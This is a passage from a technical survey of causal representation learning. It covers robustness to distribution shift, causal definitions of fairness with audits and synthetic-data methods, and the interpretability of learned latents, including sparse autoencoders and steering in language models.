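The trade-off can be better in images, because knowing the scanner often adds nothing to what the rest of the image shows about the patient. Roschewitz and colleagues trained networks to give similar representations to an image and a generated version of it that simulates another scanner. Across five sets of chest X-rays and mammograms, these networks were more robust to changes of scanner than networks trained only with generic alterations such as cropping. The improvement was greatest for scanners that were rare in the training data, and accuracy also improved on data like the training set. The method needs a record of which scanner took each image, and it protects only against changes that the generator can simulate.

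*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) applies the idea to ordinary photographs. Its model generates an object's shape, its texture and the background separately, then combines them in unusual ways, such as one animal's shape with another's texture. Adding these images to the training data made classifiers more robust on tests with misleading colours and backgrounds, but slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

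A faulty generator can make the classifier worse. If the generator removes signs of disease when it makes an image look as if it came from another scanner, the altered image keeps a label that no longer fits, and the classifier learns to ignore those signs. Xing and colleagues' generator, for example, often failed to preserve a patient's effusion status when it changed the direction of a chest X-ray.

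An auditor can use the same images to test a finished classifier by changing the scanner, keeping everything else fixed and checking whether the diagnosis changes. For the predictor $0.2C + 0.8S$, raising the marker by 1 raises the prediction by 0.8, which measures how much the model depends on the marker. But the test doesn't show whether that dependence is harmful, since the marker helps at any hospital where its noise variance is below 1.5. The test also counts the effects of any unintended changes by the generator against the classifier, a limitation that Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge in their own audit.

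### Do robust agents need a causal model?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt argue in the opposite direction, starting from an agent that is already robust and asking what it must have learned. The agent's utility depends on its decision and on variables in its environment, which follow a causal model. A shift is an intervention on these variables, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent's regret under a shift is the difference between its expected utility and the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve.

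Their theorem states that if an agent has zero regret under all such shifts, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect utility. This holds for almost all environments, under two main conditions. The agent's decision must not influence the other variables that affect utility, and no single policy can be best under every shift. If the regret is small but not zero, the policies determine an approximate causal model, which becomes exact as the regret goes to zero. The proof works by gradually changing the mixture of two interventions until the agent's best decision changes. The mixture at which this happens reveals a fact about the underlying probabilities, and enough of these facts determine the model.

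The theorem concerns decisions in environments with discrete variables, but the smoking example illustrates the idea. A doctor who always knows how the blood test works would give the marker a weight of 0.8 when its noise variance is 0.25, a weight of 0.5 when the variance is 1, and a weight of $-0.8$ when the scale is reversed. Somebody who saw only these weights could work out how the marker depends on the disease.

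This kind of robustness differs from the invariance that IRM optimizes for. The predictor that uses only $C$ has the same error everywhere, but its regret is 0.8 at the training hospital, where a better predictor has an error of 0.2. Its regret is the same when the marker is reversed. The theorem therefore doesn't support ignoring unstable features. It also assumes the causal variables are given, so it doesn't imply that an agent must recover them from pixels in separate coordinates, or that training needs an explicitly causal objective.

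A causal model is not enough to make an agent robust, because the agent also needs to know what has changed. A doctor who knows both equations from the training hospital, but not that the new laboratory reports the marker on an inverted scale, would still predict with $0.2C + 0.8S$ and have an error of 5.96. Unlabelled records from the new hospital could help, since the covariance between $C$ and $S$ is 1 at the training hospital and $-1$ after the reversal. But the covariance would also be $-1$ if smoke now reduced the disease and the marker worked as before, so the doctor has to know which of the two mechanisms changed to choose the right correction.

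## Fairness

A hospital may want its model to give the same diagnosis whichever scanner took the image. A law school may likewise want its predictions not to depend on an applicant's race. Deleting race from the data isn't enough, because race may affect other features, such as test scores.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a causal definition. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ a person's other recorded features, $U$ the noise terms and $\hat Y$ the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features $x$ and attribute $a$, every prediction $y$ and every alternative value $a'$,

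$$P\big(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big).$$

The left side describes the actual prediction for the person. To get the right side, we recompute the features that depend on $A$ by the usual three steps and then apply the predictor.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the definition without the recomputing, as if all other attributes stayed constant. That would be a much weaker test, because any predictor that ignores race would pass it.

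Leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs is too weak a condition for fairness, as an example from Kusner and colleagues shows. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but have no more accidents than anyone else. In a linear version, the preference for red is $X = A + U$ and the accident risk is $U$, where $A$ is a fair coin representing race and $U$ is independent of it with variance 1. The best linear prediction from $X$ alone has a slope of $1/1.25 = 0.8$, so a driver with the same temperament but the other race would have a predicted risk 0.8 higher or lower. The insurer has to use race to avoid penalising drivers for it, because computing $X - A = U$ gives a driver's exact risk, which is a counterfactually fair prediction.

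A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute $A$ doesn't affect. Noise terms qualify if they are independent of $A$.

### Predicting law-school grades

Kusner and colleagues applied the definition to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from earlier grades, entrance exam (LSAT) scores, race and sex. They believed that race and sex affect both earlier grades and exam scores, so a fair predictor could not use any of the recorded features directly.

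They tried two ways around this. One assumes a hidden variable, "knowledge", which is independent of race and sex and affects all the grades and scores. The model infers each student's knowledge and predicts from that alone. The other subtracts the score expected for the student's race and sex from each actual score, and predicts from the differences. If the average exam score is 35 in one group and 40 in another, a student with 38 in the first group counts the same as one with 43 in the second.

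| Predictor | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Scores relative to expectation | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors are slightly less accurate. But their error is measured against first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues also consider biased, so some of the lost accuracy may come from no longer reproducing that bias.

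The test of the two ordinary predictors took the knowledge model as the truth and simulated students with their actual and altered race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions, even when the predictor didn't use race. Changing sex made little difference, because sex hardly affects the scores in the fitted model. The predictor based on knowledge would pass this test by construction.

### Equal rates and permitted paths

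Demographic parity requires only that all groups receive positive predictions equally often. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness is nearly the same as demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this.

In one direction, if $A$ is independent of the noise terms, the noise terms have the same distribution in every group, and so do the predictions of a counterfactually fair predictor. The rates are therefore equal.

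The converse fails, as the earlier example of the drug suggests. If $\hat Y = A \oplus U$, with $A$ and $U$ independent fair coins, both groups have equal rates, but changing anybody's group would reverse their prediction. Rosenblatt holds that any predictor with equal rates can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. Predicting from $U$ alone would achieve this here, but the change is not trivial for the people in one group, because it reverses the decision for all of them.

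Rosenblatt's practical point seems stronger. Two simple algorithms beat three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed across several data sets. Both keep individuals in the same order within their group, much as subtracting the group's average from each exam score does.

A third notion, path-specific fairness, forbids some causal influences of the protected attribute and permits others. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) describes the case in detail. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments. Women had applied more often to departments with more applicants per place.

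If sex influences the choice of department, it affects admission indirectly. A counterfactually fair predictor of admission couldn't use this influence, but a path-specific rule could permit it and forbid only the direct effect of sex. The direct effect is how admissions would change if all applicants kept the department they chose and only the sex on their forms changed. Which paths are acceptable is a moral or legal question that can't be settled from the data. According to *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), path-based notions measure discrimination against groups, whereas counterfactual fairness concerns individuals.

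### Generating data without unfair paths

An agency that publishes data can't control how others train models on it. *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) therefore removes unfair influences from the data, using a generative adversarial network built around a causal graph.

1. Each column of the table gets its own generator, which receives the column's causal parents and fresh noise. A discriminator compares complete generated rows with real ones.
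2. The publisher chooses a fairness definition, which determines the arrows to remove.
3. The model generates the columns in causal order. To remove the arrow from sex to income, it gives the income generator a random sex drawn from the population. The row still records its own sex.

The removal happens after training, so one model can produce versions of the data for several definitions. "Unawareness" removes the direct influence of the protected attribute on the outcome. Demographic parity also removes the link between the outcome and any variable associated with the attribute. Conditional fairness keeps links that run through factors the publisher accepts as explanations, such as the choice of department. (DECAF abbreviates it as CF, but it isn't counterfactual fairness.)

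Van Breugel and colleagues tested this on Adult, a census data set where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. They trained classifiers on the generated data and applied them to real people's records. Testing on real records matters because a publisher could make any table look fair by randomising the sex column, and a model trained on that table could still discriminate through columns correlated with sex in real life.

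| Training data | AUC | Gap in positive predictions between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.807 | 0.180 |
| DECAF, no arrows removed | 0.781 | 0.198 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.765 | 0.054 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 0.039 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.001 |
| FairGAN, an earlier method | 0.766 | 0.097 |

Conditional fairness removes most of the gap and lowers accuracy only slightly, while closing the gap entirely lowers accuracy much more. These accuracies are again measured on biased data. In a second experiment, van Breugel and colleagues added the bias themselves by randomly denying credit to members of one ethnic group, then tested on the unaltered approvals. As the bias grew, models trained on uncorrected data became less accurate, whereas the version for demographic parity was among the best on both accuracy and fairness.

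Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, tested whether the method depends on DECAF's particular network. They applied the same three definitions to nine generators, six of which guarantee privacy, in 2,520 runs on Adult and COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending. Removing the links reduced the gap in every family of generators. Each cell in the Adult results below gives the gap, then the AUC.

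| Generator family | No links removed | Conditional fairness | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on measured correlations between columns | 0.210, 0.794 | 0.125, 0.737 | 0.103, 0.640 |
| Causal GANs | 0.164, 0.770 | 0.036, 0.612 | 0.018, 0.535 |
| Causal diffusion | 0.159, 0.805 | 0.039, 0.622 | 0.025, 0.493 |

Golob and colleagues say that causal diffusion produces the fairest data and that the cuts lower AUC by about 0.07 to 0.15 on average. But with demographic parity on Adult, the diffusion model's data are useless for predicting income. The AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, and a classifier that guesses treats all groups alike. The likely reason for the low AUC is that almost every predictor of income in their causal graph also depends on sex or race. Conditional fairness preserves more predictive information, but still lowers this model's AUC by 0.18.

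They also compared the cuts with corrections that a user can apply later. On COMPAS, adjusting the finished classifier's predictions left a gap of 0.023, while generating data for demographic parity left 0.148. On Adult, generating the data this way left the smaller gap (0.006, against 0.015 for adjusting predictions). However, every method in that comparison was within about a point of the accuracy of always predicting the more common class, so the comparison doesn't show which method is fairest at a useful level of accuracy. Golob and colleagues reply that later users can drop a correction to the classifier but can't undo a cut made before publication.

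None of these gaps measures counterfactual fairness. As the coin example showed, equal rates are compatible with a prediction that depends on everybody's group.

### Auditing a classifier with counterfactual images

A classifier for photographs has no column for skin colour, so an auditor has to change the image. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, audited a classifier that predicts whether people in the CelebA photographs are "attractive". Their generator follows the usual three steps, with a causal graph over the labelled attributes. Because even an unchanged face comes back slightly different, they compared each counterfactual with the redrawn original and not with the photograph. Their measure is

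$$\text{bias} = P(\text{label changes from 0 to 1}) - P(\text{label changes from 1 to 0}).$$

| Change to the image | Labels changed | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 0.164 |
| Greater brightness | 19.2% | −0.001 |

Adding pale skin to either hair colour made the classifier much more likely to call the face attractive. Brightening the image alone changed as many labels, but about equally often in each direction, so brightness doesn't explain the result. The paper's results for blond hair with pale skin are inconsistent. The table gives a bias of 0.073 towards "attractive", but according to the text, most changes went the other way.

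Counterfactual fairness is defined for each person, so a classifier with zero bias is not necessarily counterfactually fair, contrary to what Dash and colleagues claim. If changing skin colour had the same effect as changing brightness, the bias would be close to zero, even though a fifth of the people would get a different label. Kusner and colleagues make the same objection to fairness measures based on average effects. The share of people whose label changes, which *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* calls the Unfairness Score, would reveal the problem.

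Dash and colleagues then retrained the classifier with a penalty for scoring a face and its counterfactual differently. The bias for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, and accuracy barely changed (82.6% to 82.3%). They used their own generator for both the retraining and the test, so the result may partly reflect the classifier adapting to that generator. They describe the method as an early prototype unsuitable for deployment.

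Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether such an audit can detect a known bias. They generated 16 versions of each patient's chest X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages, and built classifiers with increasing deliberate bias. In one series, they raised the predicted log-odds of disease for all women. Adding 1 to the log-odds left the ordinary test loss nearly unchanged (0.444 and 0.443), but the average loss over the counterfactual versions rose from 0.594 to 0.771. Across nine steps of increasing bias, the ordinary loss rose in an average of 6.3 steps and the counterfactual loss in 8.7.

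The audit is less informative about a single classifier. In a test on another hospital's data, the classifier without added bias changed its decision on 14.3% of the counterfactual images, compared with 17.4% for the classifier with the strongest age bias. Part of the 14.3% may come from generator errors rather than bias.

### Protected attributes in learned representations

These audits need labels for the protected attribute, which hospitals or companies often don't have. Causal representation learning could in principle supply the missing variable. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest extending DECAF to images by first building a causal graph over disentangled latents, because an attribute such as skin colour doesn't correspond to any single pixel. If one latent held skin colour alone, an auditor could vary it and a developer could withhold it from a classifier.

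Partial recovery would undermine both uses. Suppose skin colour $s$ and lighting $l$ are independent with variance 1, and a method returns

$$v_1 = 0.9s + 0.44l, \qquad v_2 = -0.44s + 0.9l.$$

The MCC is 0.9, which would count as a good score, but a developer who discards $v_1$ still keeps 19% of the variance in skin colour through $v_2$. An auditor who raises $v_1$ also changes the lighting, so a classifier that responds only to lighting will look biased. The experiments by Dash et al., van Breugel et al. and Ibrahim et al. all start from labelled attributes, so they don't show how large these errors would be in practice.

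One kind of incomplete recovery may do no harm to counterfactual fairness. In the two-variable example, let $z_1$ be the protected attribute and $z_2$ a test score. Several methods return the noise term $z_2 - 2z_1$ instead of the score. A counterfactually fair predictor should use exactly this term, which is the same kind of quantity as the law-school scores relative to expectation. Path-specific fairness requires the variables themselves and their graph, because it removes one influence and keeps another.

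Kusner and colleagues point out that training a representation to be statistically independent of the protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness, since the latent variables also have to correspond to real causes of the features.

### Objections and replies

Whether a predictor is counterfactually fair depends on equations that no data can confirm. If the noise in test scores has the opposite sign in one group, as in the earlier example of age and disease, a predictor that looks counterfactually fair would rank a student near the bottom instead of near the top had she belonged to the other group.

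Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data, and say researchers should treat their models as provisional. They also mention a method that enforces approximate fairness under several competing models at once, which helps if one of them is roughly right. Predicting only from recorded features that the attribute can't affect would need much weaker assumptions, but few such features usually exist.

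Hidden confounding can reverse a conclusion about which scores are fair. Suppose an unrecorded fact about a family's origins influences both a pupil's ethnic group and the region where she grows up. Pupils in one region score 10 points higher because its schools are better, and ethnic group itself has no effect on scores. If 70% of one group and 20% of the other live in that region, the groups differ by 5 points on average. A model that omits the hidden variable attributes those 5 points to ethnicity. Under that model, the raw score is unfair and an adjusted score, with the group difference subtracted, is fair. In reality, changing only a pupil's group would leave her raw score unchanged and shift her adjusted score by 5 points.

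Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to be largely unconfounded, and argue that any cause of a protected attribute, such as the mother's race, should also be treated as protected. This works only for recorded causes. Van Breugel and colleagues concede that correcting for hidden confounders is not generally possible, though their guarantee for demographic parity requires only the right statistical independences, not the right causal directions. Selection can cause a similar problem. The law-school survey covers only admitted students, and if admission depended on both race and test scores, race and knowledge would generally be correlated among them, contrary to the model's assumption.

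Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to dividing the effects of sex into direct and indirect ones. A causal graph with an arrow from sex to department treats sex as a trait that exists by itself and has effects that could each be altered separately. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a society. If so, one can't change a person's sex while holding its social meaning fixed, so direct and indirect effects can't be separated. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a social group, as a basis for debating which ways of treating that group are wrong.

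Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, also point out that a counterfactual's meaning can be ambiguous. Whether Nora would have got her loan if she hadn't been Latina depends on which alternative Nora counts as similar enough to the real one, for instance whether she must have the same income or have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Different choices can give contradictory answers. Kasirzadeh and Smart don't reject all such counterfactuals, but they want researchers to state these choices and the value judgements behind them.

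Kusner and colleagues had already replied that an intervention on race is shorthand for many more specific interventions, some of which are possible, such as randomising the names on job applications to change the race that an employer perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann aren't persuaded, and think most interpretations of such studies make the same mistake. Still, the reply seems reasonable when a decision-maker sees only a name or a photograph, because researchers can change either without changing the person's history. It is much weaker for the law-school model, whose counterfactuals require a whole life lived as a member of another race that ends with the same "knowledge". Even with photographs, Dash and colleagues generated counterfactuals for skin and hair colour but not for the label "Male", because social perceptions of gender are too inconsistent to give a causal graph free of bias.

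## Interpretability

Researchers often call causal representations interpretable, by which they may mean any of three things. A representation is stable if every training run finds the same latents. It allows separate control if a user can change one latent alone and predict what follows. It has familiar meaning if each latent corresponds to a concept that people already use, such as skin colour or age. Identifiability theorems guarantee stability under their assumptions, and the stronger ones supply part of what separate control requires, but none of them covers familiar meaning.

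### What identifiability proves

Two training runs can differ only by the ambiguity stated in a theorem, usually permutation and rescaling, if the data satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the sample is large enough and training finds the best fit. All three conditions matter in practice. On the real images from the light tunnel, the contrastive method's graphs varied widely across random initialisations.

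Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that the latents are correct. In the two-variable example, when sites differ only in their noise distributions, an iVAE can return $z_2 - 2z_1$ on every run instead of the disease variable.

Controlling latent variables separately requires recovering them up to permutation and rescaling. Predicting the downstream effects of a change also requires the causal graph. Even then, the size of a change is hard to interpret if the rescaling is nonlinear. For example, if the learned latent is the cube of the true one, moving it from 1 to 8 raises the true latent by one unit, and so does moving it from 8 to 27.

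Moran and Aragam point out that principal component analysis returns well-defined factors that often have no clear interpretation. They distinguish whether a factor can be interpreted at all from whether it matches a meaningful concept, and hold that identifiability helps only with the former, and only partly. The mixing function can also help. If a latent affects only genes that share a known function, researchers can name the latent after that function. This doesn't work for pixels, which have no such functions.

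"Meaningful" has no formal definition that a theorem could use. Moran and Aragam give the example of "size", which may refer to the size of a physical object, a file or a population. Researchers need labels, as in CausalVAE, or other outside information to determine which of these a latent represents.

### Giving a recovered variable a name

Training a network to predict each concept from labelled images can lead to "concept leakage", where a learned concept carries information that doesn't belong to it. For example, a network that learns "cow" from Swiss photographs may associate cows with mountains.

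Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, instead start with latents that a causal method has already recovered without concept labels, and use a few labelled examples to name them. Each concept $C_i$ may depend on only one latent. To find which one, they regress the concept on features of all the latents at once:

$$\min_\beta \ \frac1n \Big\|C_i - \sum_j \Phi_j \beta^j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sqrt{p}\, \sum_j \|\beta^j\|.$$

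Here $n$ is the number of labelled examples, $\Phi_j$ holds $p$ features of latent $j$ (the latent itself, or nonlinear functions of it), and $\beta^j$ holds their coefficients. The penalty pushes all the coefficients of an irrelevant latent to zero together. The method then picks the one-to-one matching of concepts and latents with the largest coefficients.

The number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of latents. For ten uncorrelated latents, each used as a single feature, and label noise a tenth as large as the latents' variation, the bound is about 130 labelled examples for a 95% chance that all ten matches are right.

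However, the bound requires the correlation between any two latents to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. Age and disease in the two-variable example have a correlation of 0.89. The finite-sample guarantee therefore excludes most cases in which one concept strongly influences another, the cases that need causal methods. Fokkema and colleagues report that the matching works well with few labels in their experiments, even when the latents are not fully separated, so the condition may be much stricter than necessary. Their version for arbitrary nonlinear rescalings is guaranteed only as the number of labels goes to infinity.

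They also assume that people's concepts coincide with the true causal variables or, in an extension, with functions of groups of those variables. This is a substantial assumption, as the example of colour shows.

### One variable or three

A person looking at an image from the light tunnel would probably describe its colour as one property. The experimenters treated colour as three variables because their computer set the red, green and blue lights separately.

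Suppose the brightnesses $r$ and $g$ of a red lamp and a green lamp vary independently with the same Gaussian distribution. One laboratory has a separate control for each lamp, so its experiments change $r$ alone or $g$ alone, and a method for single-variable interventions recovers $r$ and $g$. Another laboratory has a dimmer that changes the total $r + g$ and a tint dial that changes the balance $r - g$. The total and the balance are also independent, so the same method recovers those instead. Both results are correct, even though the two laboratories have the same distribution of images without intervention.

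The theorem assumes that there is a set of variables of which each experiment changes only one. The choice of experiments determines which set this is. If the two laboratories pooled their data, no pair of variables would satisfy the assumption for all four experiments.

Block recovery would return $r$ and $g$ together as a single vector, which one can call colour. Whether this is too coarse depends on the effects one wants to predict. Total brightness is enough to predict the response of a sensor that responds only to the total, but not that of a plant that responds only to red light, because the effect of raising the brightness by one unit then depends on which lamp supplies the extra light.

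### Valid for which causal question?

In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao and colleagues treat each learned variable as a measurement of one or more hidden causes, $\hat z_j = h_j(z_{\mathrm{pa}(j)})$, much as a thermometer reading measures temperature. They evaluate a representation for a particular calculation rather than in general. The measurements are causally valid for that calculation if using them in place of the true variables gives the same answer.

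This standard can be easier to meet than full recovery. Suppose a hidden factor $c$ influences both a treatment $t$ and an outcome $y$:

$$t = c + e_t, \qquad y = t + c + e_y,$$

where $c$, $e_t$ and $e_y$ are independent standard Gaussians. The true effect of $t$ on $y$ is 1, but regressing $y$ on $t$ alone gives 1.5. If a method returns $c^3$, its units are wrong, but anyone who knows $c^3$ also knows $c$. Adjusting for it with a flexible regression gives the correct effect of 1. A straight-line adjustment is not enough, because it removes only part of the influence of $c$ and gives about 1.29.

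If several such factors are mixed in a block and the mixing is invertible, adjusting flexibly for the block works as well as adjusting for the separate factors. The representation is therefore valid for this purpose even though none of its coordinates has a meaning.

Recovering a hidden outcome up to rescaling isn't enough to estimate a treatment's average effect on it. Suppose every untreated patient has severity 2, while half of the treated patients have severity 0 and the other half severity 3. Treatment lowers the average from 2 to 1.5. If the method returns the square of the severity, the average rises from 4 to 4.5, and the treatment appears harmful. Yao and colleagues conclude that estimating average effects on a hidden outcome, or of a hidden treatment, requires a direct measurement or other additional information. Without either, one has to use a quantity that doesn't depend on the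 scale, such as mutual information.

The T-MEX score checks whether each learned variable measures only what it should. For every learned variable $\hat z_j$ and every true variable $z_i$, it tests whether the two are independent given all the other true variables, and counts the results that differ from the expected pattern. In the two-variable example, returning the raw observations as latents gave an MCC of 0.97 and a perfect graph. But $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ still depends on $z_2$ once $z_1$ is known, so with enough data T-MEX would count one error.

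In simulations, Yao and colleagues used a learned variable to adjust for a hidden factor that influences both treatment and outcome. They compared a well-trained model, an undertrained one, and the well-trained model with two other latents deliberately mixed in.

| Model | T-MEX (lower is better) | $R^2$ with the hidden factor |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| Insufficiently trained | 1.18 | 0.667 |
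| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.939 |

The mixed version has a high $R^2$ but the worst T-MEX score, and T-MEX tracked the error in the estimated treatment effect much better than $R^2$ did. The well-trained model's score of 0.12 is about what false alarms alone would produce, since the variables should be independent in two of its three tests and each of those has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

They also tested 2,400 models on videos of ants, to estimate how exposure to a pathogen affects grooming. The test checks whether a model's output still depends on exposure after accounting for the ants' true behaviour, as it would if the model overestimated grooming among exposed ants. Among models with more than 80% accuracy, those that passed had significantly smaller errors in the estimated effect ($p = 0.0047$). This evidence is useful because accuracy alone doesn't rule out such a bias. However,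 the score requires true values of the causal variables for a sample of cases, and with a small sample the tests can miss real mixing.

### Recovering only the chosen concepts

A radiologist may care about only three of the hundreds of variables that shape a scan. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) therefore try to recover only the concepts of interest, rather than every causal factor. They assume that the data $x = f(z)$ come from a latent representation $z$, in which each concept is a direction $a$ with value $\langle a, z\rangle$. They don't claim that $z$ is the true mechanism behind the data.

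The learner receives one general data set and several filtered ones, such as images in which somebody judged the object to be dark red. The judgement is noisy, so filtering for the value $b$ reweights the density instead of cutting it off:

$$p_C(z) \propto p(z)\, q\big(b - \langle a, z\rangle\big),$$

where $q$ is the density of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, then

$$\log p_C(z) - \log p(z) = -\tfrac12\big(b - \langle a, z\rangle\big)^2 + \text{const}.$$

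As with interventions, the unknown function $f$ and the base density drop out of the comparison, and only the concept remains.

The guarantee covers $n$ one-dimensional concepts with linearly independent directions. Under mild assumptions, $n + 2$ data sets are enough to recover the concepts' values up to order, scale and shift, for any smooth injective $f$. The guarantee doesn't depend on the total number of latents, and it doesn't recover those outside the chosen directions. Rajendran and colleagues checked the result on synthetic data with a contrastive method.

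Under the weaker goal, a method can succeed without separating the causes. Suppose doctors call the sum of age and disease in the two-variable example "frailty" and filter scans by it. The comparison then depends only on $z_1 + z_2$, which equals $x_1$, so the method correctly returns $x_1$. A causal method that returned $x_1$ would have failed, because it would not have separated age from disease. Frailty has a familiar meaning here, but it doesn't allow separate control of age and disease, since raising it by 1 doesn't specify whether the patient becomes older or sicker.

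Filtering also differs from intervening. If we select patients whose disease value is 2.5, their average age is $0.4 \cdot 2.5 = 1$. If we could set everyone's disease value to 2.5, the average age would stay at 0. Recovering concepts from filtered data therefore does not show which concepts cause which.

### Predicting unseen conditions

The same kind of comparison can show when a model will be right about unobserved conditions. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes data in which an attribute $a$, such as a drug, sets a "modulator" that determines the distribution of the latent concepts $c$, and the concepts generate the observation. All candidate models share the rule that maps the modulator to the concept distribution. The theory also assumes that the observations determine the distribution of the concepts once the mixing from concepts to observations is known,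 and that every combination of concept values has positive density under every attribute.

The central quantity is the attribute potential, which measures how an attribute changes the concepts relative to a reference attribute $a_0$:

$$\Delta_a(c) = \log p(c \mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0).$$

If two models produce the same data for all observed attributes, an invertible map $\tau$ connects their concepts and satisfies $\Delta'_a(c) = \Delta_a(\tau(c))$ for each of those attributes, where the prime marks the second model. Identifiability depends on which maps satisfy these equations and keep both models in the assumed class. The two models also produce the same data for a new attribute exactly when the equation holds for it.

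In the paper's running example, each attribute $a$ multiplies a fixed density over the concepts $c$ by $e^{\langle f(a),\, c\rangle}$ and renormalises it. With $k$ concepts, $k + 1$ attributes can determine the concepts up to an affine map, provided their effects $f(a)$ differ in enough directions. With less variety, the data determine only part of the concept space.

Agreement on new attributes needs a further assumption, because one could change $f$ arbitrarily for an unobserved drug without changing it for any observed one. Suppose the effects of two drugs, $A$ and $B$, measured relative to no drug, add up in the exponent. Then $\Delta_{AB}(c) = \Delta_A(c) + \Delta_B(c) + \text{const}$, where the constant doesn't depend on $c$ and makes the density integrate to 1. Data on no drug and on each drug alone therefore determine the distribution for the combination. This resembles the additive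 baseline for gene perturbations, except that it adds differences in log-density instead of average effects. If drugs also interact in pairs but never in larger groups, then for 20 drugs, data on the 211 conditions with at most two drugs determine the distributions for all 1,048,576 combinations.

Yi and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown how well a trained model would predict such combinations. Their theory also excludes do-interventions, which fix a concept at a single value. They use "concept" for any latent that the attributes act on, whether or not people have a word for it. In the running example, the predictions for new drug combinations would be correct even though the coordinates may still be mixed with one another. A model can therefore predict a new condition even if users can't control each coordinate separately or recognize what it represents.

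### Concepts inside language models

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of activations. Many experiments have found that a concept such as the sentiment of a sentence corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so Rajendran and colleagues define concepts as directions.

Researchers have applied one identifiability framework to steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to make its answers more truthful. Assuming that the model already represents truth linearly, they offer an explanation of why this works and replace the vector with a matrix, which can change different activations by different amounts. Preliminary experiments with the language model LLaMA showed an improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. This result supports the steering method more than the identifiability theory, because the researchers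 based their assumption of linearity on earlier experiments.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They approximate an activation vector $h$ as a sum of dictionary vectors $v_k$, with a penalty that keeps most of the coefficients $s_k$ at zero:

$$\min \ \Big\|h - \sum_k s_k v_k\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |s_k|.$$

The dictionary usually has many more entries than $h$ has dimensions, whereas most causal methods assume fewer latents than observed variables. Moran and Aragam list this difference among the field's open problems. Li and colleagues classify the sparsity penalty as a generic constraint, separate from the constraints that causal methods use.

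Sparsity can produce stable features that don't match the concepts one expects. Suppose a model represents "red" as $(1, 0)$ and "car" as $(0, 1)$, so a red car has the activation $(1, 1)$. A dictionary with only these two vectors needs coefficients of 1 and 1, which sum to 2. Adding the unit vector $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ lets a sparse autoencoder represent the red car with a single coefficient of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, so a penalty on the sum favours a separate "red car" feature. The size of the dictionary and the frequency of red cars then influence whether the autoencoder learns two features or three.

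Theoretical work on when such features are identifiable is recent. Yi and colleagues cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2026) of the limits of sparse autoencoders and guarantees by Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) for recovering latent concepts, and they build their own theory on a general framework for unsupervised concept extraction by Squires and Ravikumar (2026). None of this work yet shows that the features found in a large language model are the only ones consistent with its activations.

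Even a perfectly identified feature would describe the model and not necessarily the world. A model is easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can set an activation and rerun the computation, whereas a doctor can't set a patient's age. But the causal direction inside a model may be the reverse of the direction in the world. A model trained on medical records may learn to estimate age from disease severity. In the two-variable example, the best estimate of age rises by 0.4 for each unit of severity. If the model computes age this way, raising its internal severity feature by 1 raises its internal age feature by 0.4, even though making a patient's disease more severe would not change her age.
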